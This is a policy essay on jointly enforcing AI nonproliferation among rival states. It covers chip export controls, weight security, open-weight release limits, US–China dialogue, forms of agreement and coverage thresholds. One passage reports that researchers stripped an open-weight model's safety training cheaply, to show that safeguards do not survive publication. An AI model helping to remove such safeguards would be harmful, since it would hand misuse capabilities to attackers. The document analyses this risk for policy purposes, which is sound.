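# Joint Enforcement of AI Nonproliferation: Export Controls, Security Requirements and Limits on Open-Weight Release

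## What AI nonproliferation means and why it needs more than one country

AI nonproliferation means keeping the most dangerous AI capabilities, and the chips and model files they depend on, away from actors who would misuse them. The term comes from nuclear policy, where it means stopping the spread of atomic weapons. Some of the measures are already law in individual countries. The United States, for instance, restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Other measures are only proposals. As of early December 2026, no agreement commits a group of countries that includes rivals to enforce such measures jointly.

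An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called its weights. To train the model, a developer processes enormous amounts of text and other data on specialised chips, adjusting the weights until the model performs well. The finished weights fit in a file, and anyone who has that file can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards without permission. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Engineers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations) and use it as a rough guide to how capable a model will be.

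A model is closed if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and customers use the model through an app or an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, although the training data and code often stay private. Developers can still copy some of a closed model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training a new model on its answers, which is called distillation.

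An export control is a law that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreigners. Officials can refuse the licence or grant it with conditions.

### What can spread

Chips, weights and know-how can all spread. Export controls are the natural measure for chips, because chips are physical goods, a handful of companies make the best ones, and a government can license their sale and count them afterwards. Weights are files that can spread through theft or because the developer publishes them. Security requirements address theft, but only a limit on open-weight release addresses publication.

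Know-how means research ideas, training methods and engineers' experience, and it is the hardest of the three to control. Companies can vet staff and restrict who sees what, and governments can control some technical information, but people change jobs and can pass on ideas in conversation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by the philosopher Toby Ord, recounts how Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme. Ord concluded that even precautions on that scale would not stop the key ideas of AI from leaking to rival teams.

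### Three aims under one name

People who call for AI nonproliferation may have different aims. Some want to deny dangerous capabilities to non-state actors (terrorist groups, criminal groups and individuals), and some want to deny them to a rival government. Others want to limit what every state builds, including their own. One measure can serve several of these aims, which is why people confuse them. For example, a register of every advanced chip would hamper both a terrorist group and a rival's army.

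The only aim Washington and Beijing clearly share is keeping powerful AI models away from non-state actors. During the Beijing summit of May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a protocol on best practices to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", as Avcioglu (2026) reported in *US can hold AI talks with China*. The immediate worry was Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that had exposed serious flaws in widely used software. Officials feared that criminals or terrorists could use it to disrupt the financial system, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. Chinese scholars share the concern about non-state actors. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University counted the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to such actors among the most pressing risks, according to a summary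 of her views that month in the newsletter aisafetychina. Her view is an expert opinion, not Chinese government policy, but it matches what the American side was proposing.

Denying AI to a rival is a different aim. In the same interview, Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China. In November 2026, the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). An accord with that purpose may hold together well, but China will not join it.

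The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable*, an opinion piece published after the September 2026 summit in Washington, attributed the difficulty of limiting what all states build to a collective action problem: companies cannot slow down because of other companies, and countries face the same problem with each other. The US and Chinese presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. That understanding covers how armed forces use AI but leaves open what they may build. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that it came without an explanation of how it would work.

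The US and China can share an aim without agreeing on the means. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that chip export controls stayed out of the talks when Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in September. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) had recommended leaving out both export controls and open-source policy so that the dialogue could concentrate on shared technical risks. This may help keep the dialogue going, but chip controls and rules on open release are two of the main instruments for keeping dangerous models from terrorists. Without them, the two countries can exchange warnings and testing methods and still do nothing to restrict access to those models.

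### The argument of *Superintelligence Strategy*

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued unusually explicitly for building on the shared aim. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They treat states and terrorists as separate problems. The threat of sabotage may deter a state from a reckless bid for dominance, but terrorists are less predictable, so it is sensible to limit what they can obtain.

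Hendrycks and colleagues would restrict a capability with both peaceful and harmful uses only when the harm could grow to catastrophic scale and attackers have the advantage over defenders. They believe engineered pathogens meet this test, because a pathogen copies itself while researchers are still looking for a cure. They believe the same of attacks on power and water systems, which often run old software that operators cannot easily patch. As an example of a dangerous group, they cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose members made sarin with limited expertise and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Step-by-step help from a capable model could make a similar group far deadlier.

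They propose three levers, and these do not line up exactly with chips, weights and know-how:

- Compute security means knowing where high-end chips are and stopping smugglers. Sellers would apply for licences that name the chips, the recipient and any intended transfer, and inspectors would check the declared stock in person. Firmware, the code closest to the hardware, could let a chip report its location or disable itself after an unauthorised move.
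- Information security covers weights and research ideas together. Companies would tighten access and watch for insiders, governments would share intelligence about threats, and countries would agree on a red line against releasing the weights of models with the skill of an expert virologist.
- AI security deals with models that never leave the developer. A terrorist has no need of the file if the public app will answer the question, so developers would train models to refuse, filter requests and answers, and check the identity of customers who want sensitive biological help.

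The precedent for controlling AI chips is the control of enriched uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that chips and enriched uranium are both physical and hard to make, and that quantity matters for both. For chips, they cite a correlation of over 95% between training compute and scores on standard benchmarks. Countries that supply dangerous materials have also long coordinated with each other. The Nuclear Suppliers Group aligns export controls on fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The Australia Group does similar work for the ingredients of chemical and biological weapons, including the ordinary-looking precursor chemicals used to make poison gas.

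The political claim is that enemies have cooperated on such materials before, out of self-preservation. After the Soviet collapse, the United States paid to help contain unsecured uranium and chemical weapons in Russia through the Nunn–Lugar programme. By the same logic, Washington should want China to guard its AI chips well. The proposal's security standard is consistent with this, since it calls for protection against well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders. Hendrycks and colleagues think keeping out the most capable states is implausible, and that trying would drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on.

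They are less careful in their example of chip smuggling, in which a facility in Singapore buys chips under a valid licence and reroutes them to China. That example is about denying chips to a rival, and a reader in Beijing could reasonably ask which of the two purposes the licensing system would really serve.

Nuclear history gives some support to the claim about shared interest. In the 1960s the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, expected that eight more countries might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. The United States and the Soviet Union responded with what Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes as a tacit partnership, which led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. This precedent shows rivals cooperating to stop weapons spreading to third parties, but the third parties they feared were governments, so it is weaker evidence about terrorists. The cooperation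 also came only after an earlier American proposal for international control, the Baruch Plan of 1946, had failed. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose analysis Hatz reviews, attribute the Soviet refusal to a suspicion that the plan would make American dominance permanent. In their account, the 1968 treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other. They doubt that a comparable basis for an AI agreement exists yet.

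### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The comparison with uranium works tolerably for chips but badly for weights. Uranium is scarce, and moving it leaves less behind. Inspectors can weigh it, and a programme like Nunn–Lugar can secure stocks that were previously neglected. Weights can be copied with almost no effort, and the original stays where it was. Once thousands of people have downloaded them, no authority can collect the copies. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, describing the published weights of a weapons-capable model as irreversibly proliferated. They also compare leaked weapons knowledge to a "cookbook", which is a much better comparison than uranium. Built-in safeguards do not reliably survive publication either. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments including one in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training of Llama 2-Chat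 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of compute.

Even chips resemble nuclear material less than they appear to. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that governments cannot keep any AI input from others as they can plutonium, and cites the large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, raises a deeper objection in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She distinguishes the frontier, meaning the best model at a given moment, from a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox. Building at the frontier gets more expensive every year, but reaching a fixed level gets cheaper, often so fast that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster runs on a good gaming chip a couple of years later. A terrorist needs only the fixed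 level. Toner observes that if the amount of uranium required for a bomb kept shrinking in this way, inspectors would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land.

She concludes that governments should treat the gap between the first dangerous model and its general availability as an "adaptation buffer", time to patch software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reach a similar view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, where they put the gap at a few months at most and warn that enforcement would grow more intrusive as the gap shrank. They also dispute that attackers keep the advantage, noting that powerful tools for finding software flaws have been freely available for years and that defenders use them routinely.

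These objections are strong against any promise to deny a capability permanently. They are weaker against delay, and Toner herself favours limited, targeted efforts to postpone wide availability. A joint agreement is therefore best judged by how long it delays the spread of a capability and what governments do in that time. One country acting alone does poorly by that measure.

### Why one country's restraint is not enough

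One release can make a model available to everyone, so the risk depends on all the developers able to release it. Suppose that five developers could each release a dangerous model, and that each has an independent 10% chance of doing so in any year. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance of at least one release that year is about 41%.

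Now suppose three of the five are in one country, and its government binds them perfectly. The other two remain free, so the annual risk is still 19%. Binding a fourth lowers it to 10%.

| Developers bound | Chance of a release in one year | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 93% |
| Three, perfectly | 19% | 65% |
| Four, perfectly | 10% | 41% |
| All five, imperfectly (2% a year each) | 10% | 40% |
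| All five, perfectly | 0% | 0% |

The five-year column matters because nobody can undo a release. With one developer outside the rule, the risk over five years is the same as the risk over a single year with no rule. That is still a gain, because the average wait for the first release grows from about two and a half years to ten. Each additional developer bound by the rule lowers the annual risk by more than the one before, from under 7 percentage points for the first to 10 for the last. A leaky rule that covers all five developers does as well as a flawless one that misses one of them, which is a reason to care about who joins at least as much as about how strict the terms are.

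The weakest assumption here is that developers act independently. If four hold back, the fifth's 10% odds of releasing may rise because it could win more customers, or fall if restraint becomes the norm and a release brings penalties. The number of developers will not stay at five either. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) warns that controlling which systems get built and how they spread becomes less feasible as more developers reach the frontier. With ten developers at the same odds, an agreement that perfectly binds the original four leaves an annual risk of 47% from the other six.

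## Choosing the parties and the form of the agreement

An agreement needs to include the countries that can supply what it restricts. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to a United Nations scientific panel cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A rule on model weights therefore most needs these two countries. A rule on chips needs more members, because a Dutch company makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, factories in Taiwan make most of the best chips, and smugglers route finished chips through third countries.

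Governments could organise in four ways. The states that make the restricted goods can form a club and agree not to sell to certain outsiders. The United States and China can settle terms between themselves. Countries can take parallel measures, in which each adopts similar rules under its own law without a treaty. Or they can write a treaty that any state may join.

| Form | Who must join | What can stay secret | When a government changes |
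|---|---|---|---|
| Club of supplier states | Makers of chips and chipmaking machines, and the main transit countries | A lot: allies can share intelligence and licence refusals privately | A non-binding club can fade, but national licensing laws remain until someone repeals them |
| US–China understanding | Two governments able to control their own developers | Test results and security methods, and even the terms | It may lapse, since it rests on two leaders and their envoys |
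| Parallel measures | Every country with a leading developer, each by passing its own rule | Everything except the rule itself | Each rule lasts as long as its support at home |
| Treaty open to all | In principle all 193 UN members, in practice the US and China first | The least: the text is public and inspectors need information | Leaving is hardest, but so is joining |

### A club of supplier states

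The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group are clubs of this kind. The nearest AI equivalent is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues reported that ten partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at its second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The founding declaration is non-binding, so it does not oblige members to refuse a sale. The State Department also plans a pilot with Panama's ports and customs authorities to record the origin of chips and minerals in transit. Its stated purpose is to speed up shipping, but the records could also help investigators trace diverted chips.

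The case for a club is mostly practical. It has few members, many of them already license exports, and allies can share intelligence that they would withhold from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an older export control forum that includes Russia. But China stays outside, so a Chinese developer could still publish a dangerous model however well the members guard their own.

For Dodge and Hochberg (2026), the whole purpose is to keep China out. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, a US defence think tank, calls for Washington and its allies to deny chips, cloud access, software and talent to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It cites estimates that the West's hold on key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, with the longer figure achievable only under strict controls. The estimates warrant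 some caution because a note at the end discloses that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing them, with Dodge and Hochberg editing.

They would also rely on "focused pressure on U.S. allies", which is already causing friction. UA.News' *US and EU to resume talks on China* reported that American and European officials were due to hold their first formal talks on China in more than two years, a week after Washington proposed new tariffs on EU goods. EU trade ministers were discussing a bill in the US Congress that could make ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, stop supplying and servicing equipment in China.

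The same dialogue shows how a change of government can disrupt a club. The first Trump administration launched it in 2020, the Biden administration expanded it, and then it stopped. Noah Barkin, an analyst at the research firm Rhodium Group, recalled that at the last meeting the Americans were urging a cautious EU to take the economic risks from China more seriously. He now thinks the EU has the more coherent strategy and the United States is sending conflicting signals.

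### A treaty open to all

Only a universal treaty would bind countries before they have a leading developer of their own. It would also look fairer than a rule written by the two countries with most of the computers. But 193 governments would have to agree on it, and many want more AI. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, after six months of consultations that drew over 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. The dialogue is a forum for discussion, and its present mandate covers just one more session, in New York in May 2027.

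A treaty could meet that demand by offering technology in return for restraint, as the nuclear treaty did with civilian nuclear power. Dodge and Hochberg warn against repeating this. After President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear know-how in his 1953 Atoms for Peace plan, some of the shared technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. The risk is greater for AI models, because the same model can draft a contract and a phishing campaign.

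The two largest AI powers disagree about the UN's role. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September that China wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote the same month that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported. Even if a president wanted a treaty, two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it.

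China is meanwhile building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, tentatively with headquarters in Shanghai. Asia Times (2026) counted Chinese AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, which would match the number of signatories if China is one of the 29. Chinese officials present WAICO as a platform for cooperation on innovation. According to Quartz (2026), Xi Jinping promised training programmes for developing countries at a conference in Shanghai.

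Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the conference chair's statement did call for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminals. She also notes that some in Washington regard WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica. Dodge and Hochberg go further and call WAICO a structure in which Beijing would set the rules and speed the flow of technology to itself and its allies. WAICO may do some of that, but it has a more basic limitation as a means of nonproliferation, because its members joined to gain access to AI and the United States, which has most of the computing power, is not a member.

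### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments held official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 and then went more than two years without any. At the Beijing summit of May 2026, the presidents agreed to resume them. Bessent announced a protocol to keep models from non-state actors, which was the most specific promise of the year, but the Chinese confirmation was vaguer. On 19 May Guo spoke of an "intergovernmental dialogue", according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

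The first session took place in September, alongside the eighth round of trade consultations in the United States. China's commerce ministry described it as part of the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired the session.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days, and the White House then published a fact sheet. It announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". The two sides also agreed on a channel for incidents and a further exchange by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the fact sheet and notes that it does not define "incident". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue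 amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) observes that it is equally unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

On 10 November, Bessent spoke in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said that a new round of dialogue had begun on Trump's instructions and that the two governments were setting up direct channels to warn each other promptly of serious AI incidents, according to *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported that he also hoped to exchange standards for testing large models.

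Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Xinhua's account, which did not mention armed forces, said Xi had called on both countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) printed both versions together. According to VOA, no written statement after the talks included the military point. Washington has not explained how much human involvement would be enough. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike.

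The two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other when something goes wrong, but they have made no nonproliferation commitments. Neither has promised the other that it will withhold chips, protect model weights or keep any model unpublished.

Events since late November have not changed that. UDN gave 27 November as the date of the next AI session, but neither government appears to have published an outcome by 4 December. On that day, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026), Guo accused Washington of creating a "technological iron curtain" after the United States introduced new controls on chip smuggling and on Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in December. CNA's *China warns US against imposing new tariffs* reports that their trade truce expires in January. A tariff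 dispute could easily delay the AI talks, because they have the same chairmen as the trade talks.

### Obstacles inside the two governments

The 2024 talks went badly partly because the two governments sent the wrong mix of people. The United States sent technical experts led by a White House adviser and a State Department official, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Beijing also saw the talks as another way to steady the relationship, like earlier climate talks, while Washington saw them as a specialist channel for managing security risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

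Putting the Treasury in charge solves part of this problem. Trump listens to Bessent, who has a high-ranking counterpart, and an executive order Trump signed in June made the Treasury one of the lead agencies for advanced AI at home. But Tanner and colleagues noted that the same order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology only a consultative role. The institute houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has agreements to test models from the main American companies before release. If Bessent wants to compare testing standards with China, he will need the center's staff at the talks.

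Xiao calls the general difficulty an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that companies and universities understand the newest models, but only officials can make policy or manage a crisis. She also criticises Beijing for not publishing its own agenda, which has left Washington to propose many of the topics. She proposes starting small, with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

Disagreement within one government can hinder an agreement as much as disagreement between two. The American and Chinese armed forces have been working on a memorandum to prevent accidents, but differing views within the US administration have slowed it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

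The wish to protect secrets also makes governments less candid in talks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials value the US-China talks for what they can reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read this too, which gives them a reason to say little.

### Announcing restraints that each side already favours

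MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, propose "parallel" action, an idea they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each government would adopt the safety measures it thinks right and tell the other about them, without asking for anything in return.

Their model is the November 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each side already wanted that restraint for its own reasons. Diplomats negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but neither country's compliance depended on the other's.

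To apply the method to nonproliferation, each government might list the restrictions it would keep even if the other did nothing. Officials would compare the lists and look for items that match. The leaders would then announce those items together, and each country would enforce them under its own law.

The US and China may already have similar policies. In July the US government was limiting Mythos 5, Anthropic's flaw-finding model, to approved American users. China has since proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that are capable of hacking and trained on sensitive data, according to Anews. Each government could announce that it will not let its strongest hacking models go abroad without permission. The two policies have slightly different targets, since each restricts foreigners in general, including the other country's companies, but both would make it harder for a criminal group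 abroad to obtain such a model.

The method is limited to restraints that require little sacrifice from governments. The nuclear statement required none from either president, so it is weak evidence that they would agree to a rule that hurt their own companies. MacCarthy and Schonander accept this limit. They expect Beijing would see any pressure over open-source models as an attempt to hold back its industry. They think red lines and limits on release might come later, once the two sides trust each other more.

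Parallel measures are also easy to undo. The Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide chip controls, two days before it was due to take effect. The next president could revoke the June executive order on advanced AI, and its framework for giving the government early access to models is voluntary. A statutory restriction would last longer, but Congress would have to pass it.

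### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg make the strongest case against any agreement with China. They argue that American companies would obey the rules because American courts enforce treaties, while the Chinese Communist Party stands above the courts and could make sure that Chinese companies did not comply. China is also behind in advanced models and chips, so it gains whenever a rule slows everyone else. They point to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control, and doubt that inspectors could ever verify limits on AI.

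This is a serious argument against a treaty that caps what each country may build, because secret progress would be valuable under such a treaty and an honest party could fall behind before it found out. The Versailles example supports the argument less than it seems to. By their own account, the other powers knew about the violations and lacked the will to respond, so better inspection would not have helped.

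Their claim that American companies would obey also assumes there is a law to obey. The June order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials have their own worries about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough.

The evidence on Chinese motives is mixed. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, Chinese government advisers rejected calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for slower development but supported cooperation with the United States on safety, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, put development above everything else. This doesn't seem like a plan to talk America into slowing down, but it does support Dodge and Hochberg's view that China does not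 intend to slow down itself.

Beijing complains that the controls exist to keep the United States dominant. Xiao reported that China's commerce ministry described threatened US sanctions on Chinese AI companies as "AI hegemonism". The China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. Dodge and Hochberg give the complaint some support by openly recommending controls that create "asymmetric advantage" for Washington.

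Parallel measures partly avoid this problem of distrust because a government can benefit from its own restraint even if the other side cheats. Suppose that three of the five developers in the previous section's invented example are American and two are Chinese. If Washington binds its three and China does nothing, the annual risk of a dangerous release falls from 41% to 19%. If China has already bound its two, Washington's action cuts the risk from 27% to zero.

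Whether Washington should act depends on how much the restraint would reduce sales and slow progress. The table shows the smallest reduction in annual risk that would make those losses worthwhile.

| Cost to the US, in points of annual risk | Washington's best choice | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 22 | Bind its developers whatever China does | None |
| 22 to 27 | Bind them if China binds its own | Confidence that China is acting |
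| 27 to 41 | Make a deal, though breaking it would pay | Inspection and penalties |
| Above 41 | Do nothing | No deal is worth making |

The cheating objection is strongest in the third row, where each side would prefer a deal to no deal but would do even better by secretly breaking it. The objection has no force in the first row. Rules against publishing a model that could help terrorists make a pathogen may well belong in the first row, because the victims could be anywhere, including the country that released the model. Limits on how powerful a model each country may build are much more likely to belong in the third. The example leaves out any advantage China would gain over the United States in the meantime. Including that advantage would increase the loss to Washington and move some measures down the table.

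### The position of middle powers

Middle powers are countries with some influence over AI but without the resources of the United States or China. Some can block an agreement on chips. The Netherlands has ASML, and Singapore is home to Megaspeed, a data centre company suspected of diverting restricted Nvidia chips to China. Others have their own AI developers, such as France's Mistral AI. Most have neither and depend on models made elsewhere.

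That dependence makes allies cautious about joining a denial scheme. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models, and the company withdrew the public version altogether. Washington has since lifted the controls on that version, MacCarthy and Schonander reported, but allies had learned that one order could cut them off. To win their cooperation, a supplier club could offer them secure access to models to defend their own networks. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses Mythos to find and fix software flaws, had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries by July.

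Middle powers also have less reason than Washington to choose one camp. WAICO promises them training and technology, and Pax Silica promises reliable supplies. Neither requires them to restrict a dangerous model. A US–China understanding might, but middle powers would not help write it.

One way to bring in other governments is for the United States and China to adopt parallel measures first and let others copy them. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the bilateral talks could grow into a network of specialist regulators that meets regularly but has no regulatory powers of its own. A network of national AI safety institutes has existed since November 2024, but China was not among its initial members. Its middle-power members could share testing methods with both the United States and China, if the United States accepted Chinese participation.

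## Deciding which models the rules cover

Members of any agreement have to decide which models it covers. Most existing rules and drafts set a coverage threshold and apply to models above it. Officials can base the threshold on training compute, the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) or what the model can do in a test. Compute and size are easy to state but only loosely related to danger. A test measures danger more directly, but someone has to write it, run it and convince a rival that the result is genuine.

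### Training compute

Regulators like to set thresholds by compute because developers have to plan it before training starts, and the chips and electricity leave records. The most common threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it, and the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025, used it to control exports of model weights. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, notes that California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses it too.

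The American export threshold was based on a forecast. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* quoted a December 2024 draft of the Diffusion Rule, in which government experts expected the next generation of models, trained with that much compute, to make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. The forecast concerned models built with the methods of the time, and it gave no reason to think that a model trained with half as much compute would be safe.

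The EU AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses systemic risk, and the developer must test the model, secure it and report serious incidents. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. These duties do not include a limit on exporting the model or publishing its weights.

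The lowest thresholds come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴, would both have exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and they think a limit set too high would do enormous harm.

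They would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip) outside monitored sites. If each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them need roughly five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the chip limit supports the ban fairly well. But they reach 10²² FLOP in under three weeks, so someone with a small, legal cluster could carry out training that requires approval, and inspectors would have little chance of noticing.

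Developers can stay under a compute threshold without giving up much capability. They can distil a larger model into a smaller one, or start from another company's open-weight model and count only the additional training. They can also let the finished model reason for longer before answering, which improves the answers without adding training compute. A joint rule would have to specify whether the total includes the compute used to train the original model, to generate artificial training data, and to run later rounds of training by trial and error. Otherwise two countries could adopt the same threshold but measure compute differently.

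### Parameter count

A model's parameter count measures its size. Anyone who has the weights can check it, which makes it easier to verify than training compute. But a limit on parameters is also easy to evade. ChinaTalk notes that size is a design choice, so a developer facing a limit of two trillion parameters could build a model just below it.

A size threshold is still useful for catching models with a mixture-of-experts design. These models contain many specialised blocks but use only a few of them for each piece of text. Because only some of their parameters (the "active parameters") are in use at a time, training them takes much less compute than their full size suggests, so a compute threshold can miss them. Chinese developers, who have fewer advanced chips than American ones, often choose this design.

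The choice of measure therefore affects the two countries differently. According to ChinaTalk, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model above 10²⁶ FLOP as of 20 October 2026. In 2025, Epoch had estimated that Grok 4, from the American company xAI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But four Chinese models have more than two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. An agreement based only on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would restrict American companies but, for now, would not cover any released Chinese model.

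### What China's draft covers

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. For large models, the draft sets a compute threshold (10²⁶ FLOP), a size threshold (two trillion parameters) and a test of whether the model is among the world's leaders. The consultation closed on 15 November. The draft is not yet law, although exporters already have to register transfers of the listed technologies.

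Press accounts disagree about how these tests combine. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), described controls on models that are trained on "important data" and also either have at least two trillion parameters or rank in the global top 10. Chinese regulators use "important data" to mean information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. An Associated Press report on Boston 25 News, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, described the size and capability tests without requiring that a model be trained on important data. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) listed models trained on important data alongside models that meet the technical thresholds.

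Chinese legal analysis supports Shivam's version. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, describes compute, size and capability as conditions, any one of which can bring a model under the controls. ChinaTalk reads the draft the same way. Separate entries cover training data. The draft would restrict the export of models trained on "important data" and ban the export of models trained on "core data", a more sensitive category.

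The restriction on important data has its own exceptions. One applies if anyone can legally obtain the data from public sources. Another applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, provided that it has not substantially improved core research abilities in the field, the developer has taken security measures and the model does not reproduce the data in its answers. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that a model that qualifies for an exception can still fall under the entry for core large-model technology, which suggests that a model does not have to meet both conditions to be covered. So a three-trillion-parameter model trained entirely on public web pages would be covered, and a small model trained on restricted government records might be too.

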